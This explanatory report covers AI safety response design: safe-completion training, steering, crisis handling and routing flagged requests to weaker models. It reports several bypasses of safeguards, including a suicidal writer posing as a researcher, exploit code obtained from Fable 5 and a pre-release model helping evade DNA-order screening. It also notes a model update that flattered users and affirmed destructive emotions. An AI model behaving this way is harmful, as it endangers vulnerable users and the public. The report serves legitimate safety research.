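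Measuring severity only among unsafe answers can mislead, because a model could look better by making many more minor mistakes. That does not seem to explain these results. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on the biology prompts. On the main set of prompts, Yuan and colleagues repeated the analysis as a share of all answers and again found a shift towards milder harm.

Reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison by their own view of what was safe, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

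| Measure | Matched pair: refusal training | Matched pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe or borderline safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons in which reviewers found the answer more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Average safety rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

In the matched pair, the model with safe-completion training was much more helpful but only slightly safer. Still, the share of its answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower. That share fell by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. This makes it less likely that the results merely reflect how OpenAI's automated graders score answers.

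OpenAI introduced the new reward at the same time as it replaced its policy on illicit behaviour with the more permissive "meaningful facilitation" threshold. Some of the gain in helpfulness may therefore come from permission to discuss subjects that the old policy prohibited. The paper does not test the new reward with the old policy, or the new policy with refusal training, so the size of each effect is unknown.

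The prompts also came mostly from ordinary use of ChatGPT. Some were malicious, but the researchers did not test the models against attackers who adapt their questions after each answer. The results are therefore good evidence about ordinary users but fairly weak evidence about determined attackers.

### Other ways of training the behaviour

Anthropic has also rewarded this kind of answer. Yuan and colleagues compare their method with the training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported preferring responses that both complied with its policy and were more helpful. That approach balances safety and helpfulness implicitly, through preferences between answers, instead of scoring each separately. It avoids the need for a formula to balance them, but makes it harder to see how much safety the training would trade for helpfulness.

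Another approach has the model check a draft of its answer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained models to do this with a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model first briefly summarizes the answer it would naturally give, even if the request is harmful. It then checks this summary against safety policies and writes a final answer, which is the only part the user sees.

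The idea is that attackers can disguise a request more easily than its answer. A question about a weapon may look innocent inside several layers of fiction, but a summary of the requested answer would mention the weapon. OpenAI's method also focuses on the output, but the model does not have to write a possibly unsafe answer before considering the policy.

The training set contains 80,426 examples, including harmful and harmless requests, both plain and disguised. Most models refuse to write the harmful summaries needed for such data, so the researchers got the answers from a model without safety training and had another model summarize them. They report that training on the full set defended against jailbreaks better than 13 other methods and led to few unnecessary refusals. Training on 500 examples gave comparable results.

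For most harmful requests, the trained model refuses after the check. For self-harm, where a refusal could do damage, Cao and colleagues trained it to respond supportively instead. They used 167 plain requests and 357 disguised ones, which together make up less than 1% of the training set. For the plain requests, they used answers from a general-purpose model, which already handled such requests fairly well. For the disguised requests, they had the model respond to the plain version of each. They found that this small set was enough to teach supportive responses, even to disguised requests. It may not be enough in fields like biology, where a model has to separate safe from dangerous information in much finer detail.

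The method also has a reinforcement learning version, whose reward differs from OpenAI's. For harmful requests, the reward depends only on whether the summary and final answer are safe and correctly formatted, so a bare refusal can receive as much reward as a careful, supportive answer. To get more safe completions from this stage, a developer would have to add some measure of helpfulness on harmful requests to the reward.

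Writing a draft and a check takes time, so the researchers also made an adaptive version that answers ordinary questions directly. They did this by adding 1,000 examples of direct answers to the training set. The hidden draft can also contain the information that the final answer withholds, so a developer who shows users the model's reasoning would have to hide the draft. The reinforcement learning version reduces this risk by rewarding safe drafts.

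### Steering a model without retraining it

Developers can also change a model's behaviour while it is running. *ALTSTEER* does this by activation steering, which makes a behaviour more likely by adding a vector associated with that behaviour to the numbers inside the model.

The method uses two directions. To find the refusal direction, the researchers took the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts it refused and subtracted its average on harmful prompts it answered. To find the direction for offering alternatives, they compared refusals that give a reason and suggest something safer with refusals that do neither. They then removed the part of the second direction that overlapped with the first.

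Before the model answers, the system measures how closely the model's internal activity matches the refusal direction, averaged over all layers. If the average is positive, the system starts steering the model. The push towards refusal weakens as the answer goes on, while the push towards alternatives grows, so the answer should open by declining and then move on to something useful.

The researchers tested this on harmful requests from four benchmarks. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The last column is the product of the first two.

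| Steering | Answers that offer an alternative | Share of those alternatives that are unsafe | Unsafe alternatives as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| Towards refusal only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Towards alternatives only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| Both | 74.6% | 18.0% | 13.4% |

Steering a model only towards offering alternatives makes it offer them much more often, but a quarter of them contain unsafe content. Steering it towards refusal first reduces that share and produces even more alternatives. Using both directions raises the proportion of answers with a safe alternative to 61.1%, from 22.4% without steering.

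That is a large improvement in helpfulness, but unsafe alternatives also become about six times as common. The figures leave out answers that simply comply, so they do not show how the total number of unsafe answers changed. Even so, a leak in 13% of answers to harmful requests seems far too high for a field where one detailed answer could be catastrophic.

The benefit also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, already offered alternatives in about 90% of cases. With steering, the unsafe share of those alternatives rose from 6.1% to 8.0%, and the share of answers with a safe alternative fell from 84.3% to 83.1%. A developer should therefore measure what a model does by default before adding anything.

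This steering method leaves ordinary answers mostly unchanged. Llama's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 74.6% without steering and 74.3% with it. Under CAST, an earlier steering method whose trigger often fired on mathematics questions, accuracy fell to 0.4%. But because the newer method's trigger is more cautious, it missed about 23% of harmful inputs on Llama, and the model responds to those as it would without steering.

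Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, so a company that only calls someone else's model through an API normally cannot use it. The limitations section of *ALTSTEER* suggests that rewriting an answer afterwards may produce better responses where generating text twice is practical. Rewriting also requires a detector to identify which answers need it.

### Safe completion in OpenAI's 2026 models

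OpenAI now uses the term "safe completion" more broadly than it did in 2025. The change appears in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The GPT-5.6 card reported OpenAI's main safety tests under the heading "Disallowed Content", with a metric called "not_unsafe". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the corresponding section "Safe Completions" and the metric the "safe completion rate". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the heading.

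The safe completion rate measures how often the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A bare refusal would normally count as safe, so a high rate doesn't mean that the model is giving useful partial answers. OpenAI separately tests how helpfully the model handles legitimate requests. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on the two measures together, with fewer refusals of harmless requests and fewer excessive or judgmental caveats.

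The 2026 card also covers situations that the original research barely addressed. For users who are, or appear to be, under 18, the policies set stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and age-restricted goods. The safe part of an answer can therefore be smaller for a teenager than for an adult.

For agents, OpenAI tests the actions as well as the final message. Testing only the message could miss an agent that writes a careful, limited reply after sending the email or making the purchase that caused the harm. Partial help is also harder to define for agents. An agent might safely research a topic but not contact anyone, for example, so the developer has to decide which uses of each tool to allow.

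OpenAI has also made the boundary depend on the user. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can have the model decline a wider range of dual-use requests from people flagged as potentially high risk. This fits the cost rule described earlier, but the same question can get different answers, and a researcher flagged by mistake loses some of the benefit of safe completion.

A model's refusal boundary can get worse from one version to the next. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after they became less resistant to jailbreaks.

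SecureBio, an outside organisation that evaluates biological risks from AI, tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help evade the screening that catches dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the separate biology classifiers turned off. That variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

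In some cases, the model replaced the high-risk DNA sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping to evade the screening. SecureBio acknowledges that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that the same help could still work for harmful sequences. The model withheld the wrong part of the answer, because the evasion method was itself dangerous. The report does not attribute this behaviour to safe-completion training, but any model that tries to answer only the safe part of a request could make the same mistake.

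After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers. The versions with full production safeguards had already blocked all the requests. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, since attackers may get around classifiers and developers may turn them off for trusted users. A full refusal was better for this task because there was no obvious way to explain the evasion safely.

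## Redirecting people in distress or danger

A full refusal can be the best response to someone trying to evade DNA screening, but it can harm a user who is in danger. A teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may never have told anyone before. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh et al., 2026) argues that a stock helpline message could feel dismissive to that teenager and discourage them from seeking help again. The paper attributes the use of these messages mainly to companies' wish to avoid liability.

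Surveys of users make the harm plausible, though they don't measure it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%). About 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them feared being hospitalized and leaving nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's.

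A helpline number alone doesn't address these worries. Many of the respondents may also already know of one, since 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. But in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, more than half had never tried to contact a helpline.

### What a good response contains

A good response acknowledges what the person has told the chatbot, leaves out anything that could help them hurt themselves, offers a specific way to get help and keeps the conversation going. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply that does all of this for a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the user's fear but tells them that no aircraft can do this. It offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests talking to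 a professional or a friend, and gives the number of the US crisis line, 988. It ends by asking what feels most frightening. The reply is long, though, for someone in a panic.

To leave out harmful detail, a model has to consider the whole conversation, because an ordinary-looking question can mean something different after a user has shown signs of distress. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got around a chatbot's safeguards while suicidal by presenting himself as a student doing research.

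A chatbot can do more than give the user a phone number. Clinicians call it a "warm handoff" when one provider puts a patient directly in touch with the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot can at least make contact easier. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest it help the user practise a call to a crisis line or write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest drafting a short message to a friend, as long as the chatbot doesn't assume that the friend is safe to approach.

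Varadarajan and colleagues also asked their respondents to rank six replies to an explicit statement of suicidal intent. The most preferred reply acknowledged the user and then showed standard crisis resources. Respondents disagreed about connecting the user to a person immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Those who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year had a weaker preference for resources and handoffs than the others. Respondents were judging hypothetical replies, and the reply people prefer may not be the safest. Still, people at risk could learn to hide what they are thinking if they dislike the response they get.

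Sympathy is also inadequate if the model doesn't direct the person to help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared general-purpose chatbots with companion apps, which act as a friend or partner. When simulated users expressed suicidal thoughts, the companion apps did a fair amount of non-judgmental listening, but their crisis-referral coverage was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

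### ChatGPT's router and its retrained model

From September 2025, the ChatGPT router described earlier sent individual messages that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The blogger Reece (2025) welcomed the plan, arguing that ChatGPT should slow down and use its best reasoning model for a user in distress, as it would for any other hard problem.

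OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 October the company updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that answers without lengthy reasoning, to recognise distress and respond to it better. OpenAI reported that the updated model handled distressed users' messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. The router therefore began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead if users had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT, so that they would get help sooner. This suggests that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier advantage had come less from its reasoning than from gaps in GPT-5 Instant's training.

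To train the new behaviour, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad responses in sensitive conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal responses, rated the models' answers or advised on the approach. The work covered suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance on AI, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania.

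OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT.

### What the 65–80% figure measures

OpenAI reported that its improvements led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. This range comes from estimates on real ChatGPT traffic, shown in the second column below. The other columns show results from deliberately difficult test conversations.

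| Area | Fall in inadequate responses, real traffic | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% to 97% |

The figures for real traffic compare the new system with the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also set the standard itself, although outside experts reviewed it. The estimates can only cover conversations that OpenAI detected, and it says that detecting them is difficult.

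The automated scores rose most, but they are the least informative about ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the tests, which the company built around cases its existing models handled badly. The August model was therefore bound to score poorly on them. Some of the improvement might have appeared with any new model that made different mistakes.

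The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on an automated grader. They show a smaller but still large improvement, though the comparison is with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the quality of these responses.

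None of these figures isolates the router's effect. The fall for suicide and self-harm, for example, reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model. More importantly, the figures all measure the quality of ChatGPT's responses, not whether more users called a helpline, told a friend or stayed safe.

### ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, and later work focused on danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. If someone talks about suicide on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines on Wednesday, ChatGPT might then answer more carefully.

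In OpenAI's internal tests, the May updates improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50% in long conversations. Across separate conversations, the gain was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in a summary could make a harmless question look alarming. These tests, too, measured only responses. OpenAI also launched an optional feature in May for alerting a trusted contact.

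In October 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna became the main models in ChatGPT's chat tab. The entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* does not mention the distress router, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models for these messages.

### Crisis banners

On Claude.ai, the model keeps answering when the self-harm classifier puts up its crisis banner. The banner's helplines come from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries, so users see services near them. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner may also link to a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, which takes about five minutes and requires no account. Users can dismiss the banner, and it won't reappear for about two hours.

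The main advantage of this design is that the two parts can fail separately, so the banner may still show a helpline if the model doesn't mention one. The model can also focus on the person instead of listing phone numbers. But the banner shows much the same resources to a novelist writing about suicide as to someone in danger, so the model still has to find out what the user needs.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The figures for Opus 4.1, an earlier model, were 97.2% and 56%, so most of the difference between the two models was visible only in the longer conversations.

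Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts that represented teenagers, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources and kept doing so when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. But Common Sense Media also found that Claude often misjudged when to give information, when to listen and when to refer users to other help. The organization advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

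Under Google's published policy for Gemini, as Saltz and Leibowicz summarise it, the model would redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a prompt probably concerned suicide or self-harm. They doubt that ending a chat with a phone number meets clinical standards for adequate support.

### When the user declines help

Most tests stop at the first referral, but many people will decline it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a statement about suicidal thoughts. The simulated user then declined every referral, up to ten times, and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

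The chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five model lines that the researchers tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner. In OpenAI's two lines, the average number of refusals the chatbot persisted through fell by about half.

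The Claude models gave up on the referral but still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. The researchers used the models through an API without system prompts, so the results don't reflect Claude.ai's banner or any similar protections in other apps. This may partly explain why Common Sense Media found Claude more persistent.

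Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Suicide prevention courses for teachers, clergy and other non-clinicians teach people to ask this. It seems a better use of a second reply than repeating a helpline number, especially if the user is refusing help because they fear being a burden or being taken to hospital. The chatbots that stopped urging outside help soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make the user less likely to contact other people.

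### Whether referrals change what people do

There is much less evidence on behaviour, and most of it comes from simpler systems. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, ran a randomised trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. The 1,222 participants had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the helpline. All were asked to pick a reason for their reluctance. Half then read a message that addressed that reason, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help, and the rest read the site's usual advice. Both groups finished with a choice between a helpline button and an exit button.

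Among the 772 people who completed the trial, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message used the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of those who got the usual advice. This difference could easily be due to chance. But people who got the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later.

This suggests that better wording alone may not bring people to a helpline. It doesn't show that referrals are useless, because everyone in the trial received some referral. About a third of a reluctant group clicked through, whereas fewer than a tenth of the people who take the site's ordinary self-test go on to the contact page. A prominent button may matter more than the text above it, though the two groups are not strictly comparable and people who click may not call.

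People can also like a tool without doing what it suggests. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a smartphone tool that participants gave an average usability score of 76.7 out of 100, but they made little use of crisis resources during the study.

The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues comes closest to outcome evidence for today's chatbots. About 89% of respondents had seen an AI suggest professional or crisis support, but these suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49).

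That result is a good reason to test suggestions to turn to friends, but it doesn't prove they work. Respondents were recalling a year of conversations, and people who have someone to turn to may be more likely to get the suggestion and act on it. The result for professional referrals is also too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

Referrals by trained people have limited success too. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes one that followed up 376 callers to a US crisis line. Of the suicidal and crisis callers who were referred to mental health care, 44% went on to use it. We probably shouldn't expect a chatbot to do better by giving users a phone number.

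Search engines have shown helpline numbers for years, but *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found no published data on whether Google's notice increases helpline use. It also describes a Japanese project that used search advertisements to lead people into an email consultation. Participants' suicidal thoughts had fallen significantly four weeks later, though some might have improved anyway. Leading people straight into a conversation is closer to a warm handoff than showing them a list of numbers.

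According to Nepal and colleagues, nobody has yet tested which kind of chatbot follow-up best encourages people to seek help. A company with many users could test this by randomly varying the chatbot's reply after a user declines a referral, then later asking consenting users whether they had contacted anyone. Every version of the reply would have to meet the same minimum safety standard.

### Objections and replies

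Many users object that these systems treat ordinary emotion as a crisis. In September 2025, The Decoder reported on a user's technical review, which found that ChatGPT often moved harmless emotional or personal prompts to a stricter model. Some users found this patronising. Because real crises are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of these and flagged 1% of all other messages, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

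OpenAI replies that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Anthropic similarly says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. This is a better reason for showing a banner, which a user can dismiss in a second, than for changing the model or withholding an answer.

Repeated helpline messages are another common complaint, and there is some evidence that they do harm. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, respondents who encountered more generic or repetitive replies also tended to report worse outcomes, although the survey can't establish the cause. But companies can't simply drop the referral, because California has required companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services since January 2026, and a person who declines help once may accept it later. Anthropic's two-hour gap between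 banners is one compromise. Another is to give the number once, ask what makes it hard to use, and return to it if the danger seems to increase.

The router also switched users away from the model they had chosen, sometimes just after they had confided in it. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold. A sudden change of tone could feel like a rejection, much as a refusal might, and ChatGPT told users which model was active only when they asked. But the model a user likes best can be the wrong one in a crisis. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 after it became more flattering and affirmed destructive emotions. A company can avoid most of these switches by training every model it offers to handle distress well.

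## Passing the request to a less capable model

When a safeguard flags possible misuse, a company can pass the request to a model that is worse at the dangerous task. This is called fallback, and it became Anthropic's usual response to a classifier alarm when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. ChatGPT's distress router, by contrast, moved people to a model that OpenAI expected to handle the conversation better.

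Fallback makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that less capable models lack. Without safeguards, Fable 5 could help with some cyberattacks and biological research in ways that earlier models and search engines can't. If an older model answers a flagged request, an attacker gets less dangerous help, and a harmless user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic argued at the launch that an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model, was far better for the user than a refusal from Fable 5.

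Fallback also let Anthropic release Fable 5 earlier. The company says that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months, which is why it accepted such a broad biology classifier at first. One danger is that a company may tolerate more false positives because each one seems to do little harm, even though the harm is not small for a biologist who gets the weaker model all day.

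### When a weaker model is the better choice

In terms of the costs introduced earlier, fallback has a lower expected loss than refusal when

p / (1 − p) < (C for refusal − C for fallback) / (H for fallback)

The left side is the odds that the alarm is real. On the right, the numerator is how much better off a harmless user is with the weaker model's answer than with a refusal, and the denominator is the harm the weaker model could still do. The earlier illustrative figures give (10 − 3) / 20, or 0.35, which corresponds to the same upper limit as before, a probability of about 26%. If the weaker model could do twice as much harm, the limit would fall to about 15%. If instead its answers were poorer and a harmless user lost 9 units rather than 3, the limit would be about 5%.

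The weaker model has to be bad at the dangerous task but good at the harmless tasks that resemble it. This is difficult when both need the same skill, such as finding flaws in code.

The less capable model also has to be worse at the particular task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case where it was not. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

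Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor, which seems fair. But the same result means that passing these requests to Opus 4.8 offers little protection unless its own safeguards stop them, because switching to a weaker model only protects against what that model can't do.

Passing a request to a weaker model does little to reduce some harms. For example, an old model can write a threatening letter about as well as a new one.

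Attackers might also split up a job, giving the strong model the parts that look harmless and leaving only the flagged part to the weaker one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, lists this kind of splitting as an under-studied risk. Fallback can't prevent it, because the strong model's share of the work never triggers the safeguard.

### Which requests Anthropic passes on

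When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires, the API usually reports one of five categories:

- "Cyber" covers help with attacks on computer systems, such as writing malware.
- "Bio" covers help with biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods.
- "Frontier_llm" covers help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
- "Reasoning_extraction" covers attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning. Competitors could use this reasoning to train a copy, a practice called distillation.
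- "General_harms" covers the rest of Anthropic's usage policy.

The response depends on the category and on the model the user chose. The table combines the API documentation with Anthropic's help pages for Fable and the Opus models, including *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Flagged content | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
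| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Frontier model development, such as low-level code for certain AI chips | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No classifier for this |
| Reasoning extraction | The API recommends no fallback, so the refusal stands | Refusal | Refusal |

Opus 5 can answer biology questions that Opus 5.5 has to hand off, because Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. When Fable 5 launched, its biology questions went to Opus 4.8. Sending them to Opus 5 instead gave legitimate users better answers without any change to Fable 5.

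Fable 5's users previously got no notice when the frontier development safeguard acted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

Anthropic initially sent distillation attempts on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 as well, but the API now recommends no fallback for reasoning extraction. The lack of a fallback probably inconveniences legitimate users less here than it would in other categories. Many of them trigger the safeguard by accident, with a template that asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers. Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt, and they can still ask for a short explanation or a summary of the reasoning.

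### One request in the API record

Developers who set up fallback on the API can let Anthropic choose the model for each category, or they can list up to three models in the order the API should try them.

Anthropic illustrates the result with a request to Fable 5 that lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The message is only a greeting, but the record shows what would happen if the cyber classifier fired on it.

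| Part of the record | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| model | claude-opus-4-8 | Opus 4.8 wrote the answer. |
| First block of content | fallback, from claude-fable-5 to claude-opus-4-8 | The request changed hands before Fable 5 wrote anything. |
| Trigger within that block | refusal, category "cyber" | The cyber classifier caused the switch. |
| Second block of content | text | This is the answer for the user. |
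| stop_reason | end_turn | Opus 4.8 finished normally. |
| First attempt under usage | claude-fable-5, 535 tokens in, 0 out | Fable 5 produced no output. |
| Second attempt under usage | claude-opus-4-8, 412 tokens in, 264 out | Opus 4.8 read the request and answered it. |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

A refused request returns the HTTP status code 200, which indicates success, even when no fallback model answers. Software that only checks for errors will therefore not detect refusals. Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each fallback answer, and to set an alert for when the two counts diverge, because a growing gap would mean that more users are getting refusals.

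Developers can easily leave part of a program without a fallback. If an agent's tools call other models, those calls don't inherit the fallback setting. Code that resends failed requests also needs the setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 and large batch jobs don't support fallback within the API, so the developer has to resend any refused requests to another model.

### Switching in the middle of an answer

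If a classifier fires during a streamed answer, the API marks the break and the fallback model continues in the same stream. The fallback model can read the first model's text but not its reasoning. Switching models doesn't remove text the user has already received, so the classifier can only block a dangerous sentence by firing before it appears.

When the developer has asked for the whole answer at once, the API drops the unfinished answer and the fallback model starts again. This seems safer, and the answer probably reads better because one model wrote all of it, but the user has to wait for the complete answer.

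### What happens to the rest of the conversation

The flagged text stays in the conversation, so sending the next message to the strong model would probably trigger the same safeguard. To avoid this, the API sends later messages straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic stores a fingerprint of the conversation for this purpose, not its content. This routing isn't guaranteed, so a developer's program has to handle cases where the API tries the original model again.

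In Claude's apps, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user does switch back, the flagged message may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. A single false positive can therefore worsen more than one answer, especially in a long coding session.

People who would rather reword a question than have a weaker model change their code may prefer to turn off automatic switching, so that a triggered safeguard only pauses the conversation.

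### When the fallback model is unavailable

If the less capable model is overloaded, or the developer has reached the limit on requests to it, the API doesn't attempt the fallback. It returns the original refusal, usually with the name of a model that the developer can try directly.

Developers need to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model. If they estimated it by counting alarms, they would reserve too little, because one alarm can redirect an hour of later messages. Demand can also jump when Anthropic changes a classifier, even if the developer's users haven't changed what they do.

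If Fable 5 is overloaded, the API returns an error to the developer and doesn't try the fallback model, because only a classifier alarm triggers a switch.

### OpenAI's rerouting to GPT-5.2

OpenAI started passing some suspected cyber requests to a weaker model in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability, meaning it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model was this capable, but couldn't rule it out.

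OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out content related to cybersecurity, then a reasoning model to judge how dangerous it was. Penetration testing tools and advanced vulnerability research could count as high-risk dual use, while stealing data or deploying malware counted as harmful. OpenAI used the results to reroute some high-risk traffic and to decide which accounts to investigate.

OpenAI tested the second check on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 77.8% of the risky prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. It caught 88.8% of the model's risky responses, and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. These figures don't measure what share of flags would be correct on ordinary traffic, where risky requests are rarer but harmless ones are easier to recognise. Still, they show that OpenAI accepted many false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

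The weaker fallback model was GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for developers. Whether it was weaker at hacking depends on the test. The table compares GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the tested model closest to the fallback. Irregular, an outside security company, ran its own challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: complete attacks on simulated networks | 80% | 47% |
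| Irregular: attacks on simulated networks | 86% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 53% |

The first row exaggerates the gap. OpenAI reports no result for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 4 of the 15 scenarios, and all four count as failures in the 47%. On the other 11, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10 and GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 7. Irregular's comparison is also flawed because the two models ran in different software.

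GPT-5.2 was probably worse at long attacks with many steps, but these results give little reason to think it was worse at the individual steps. Rerouting may also have reduced the risk because GPT-5.2 Thinking followed OpenAI's cyber policy slightly more closely in tests. If so, some of the protection came from the fallback model refusing more often, and some of those extra refusals would have affected legitimate users.

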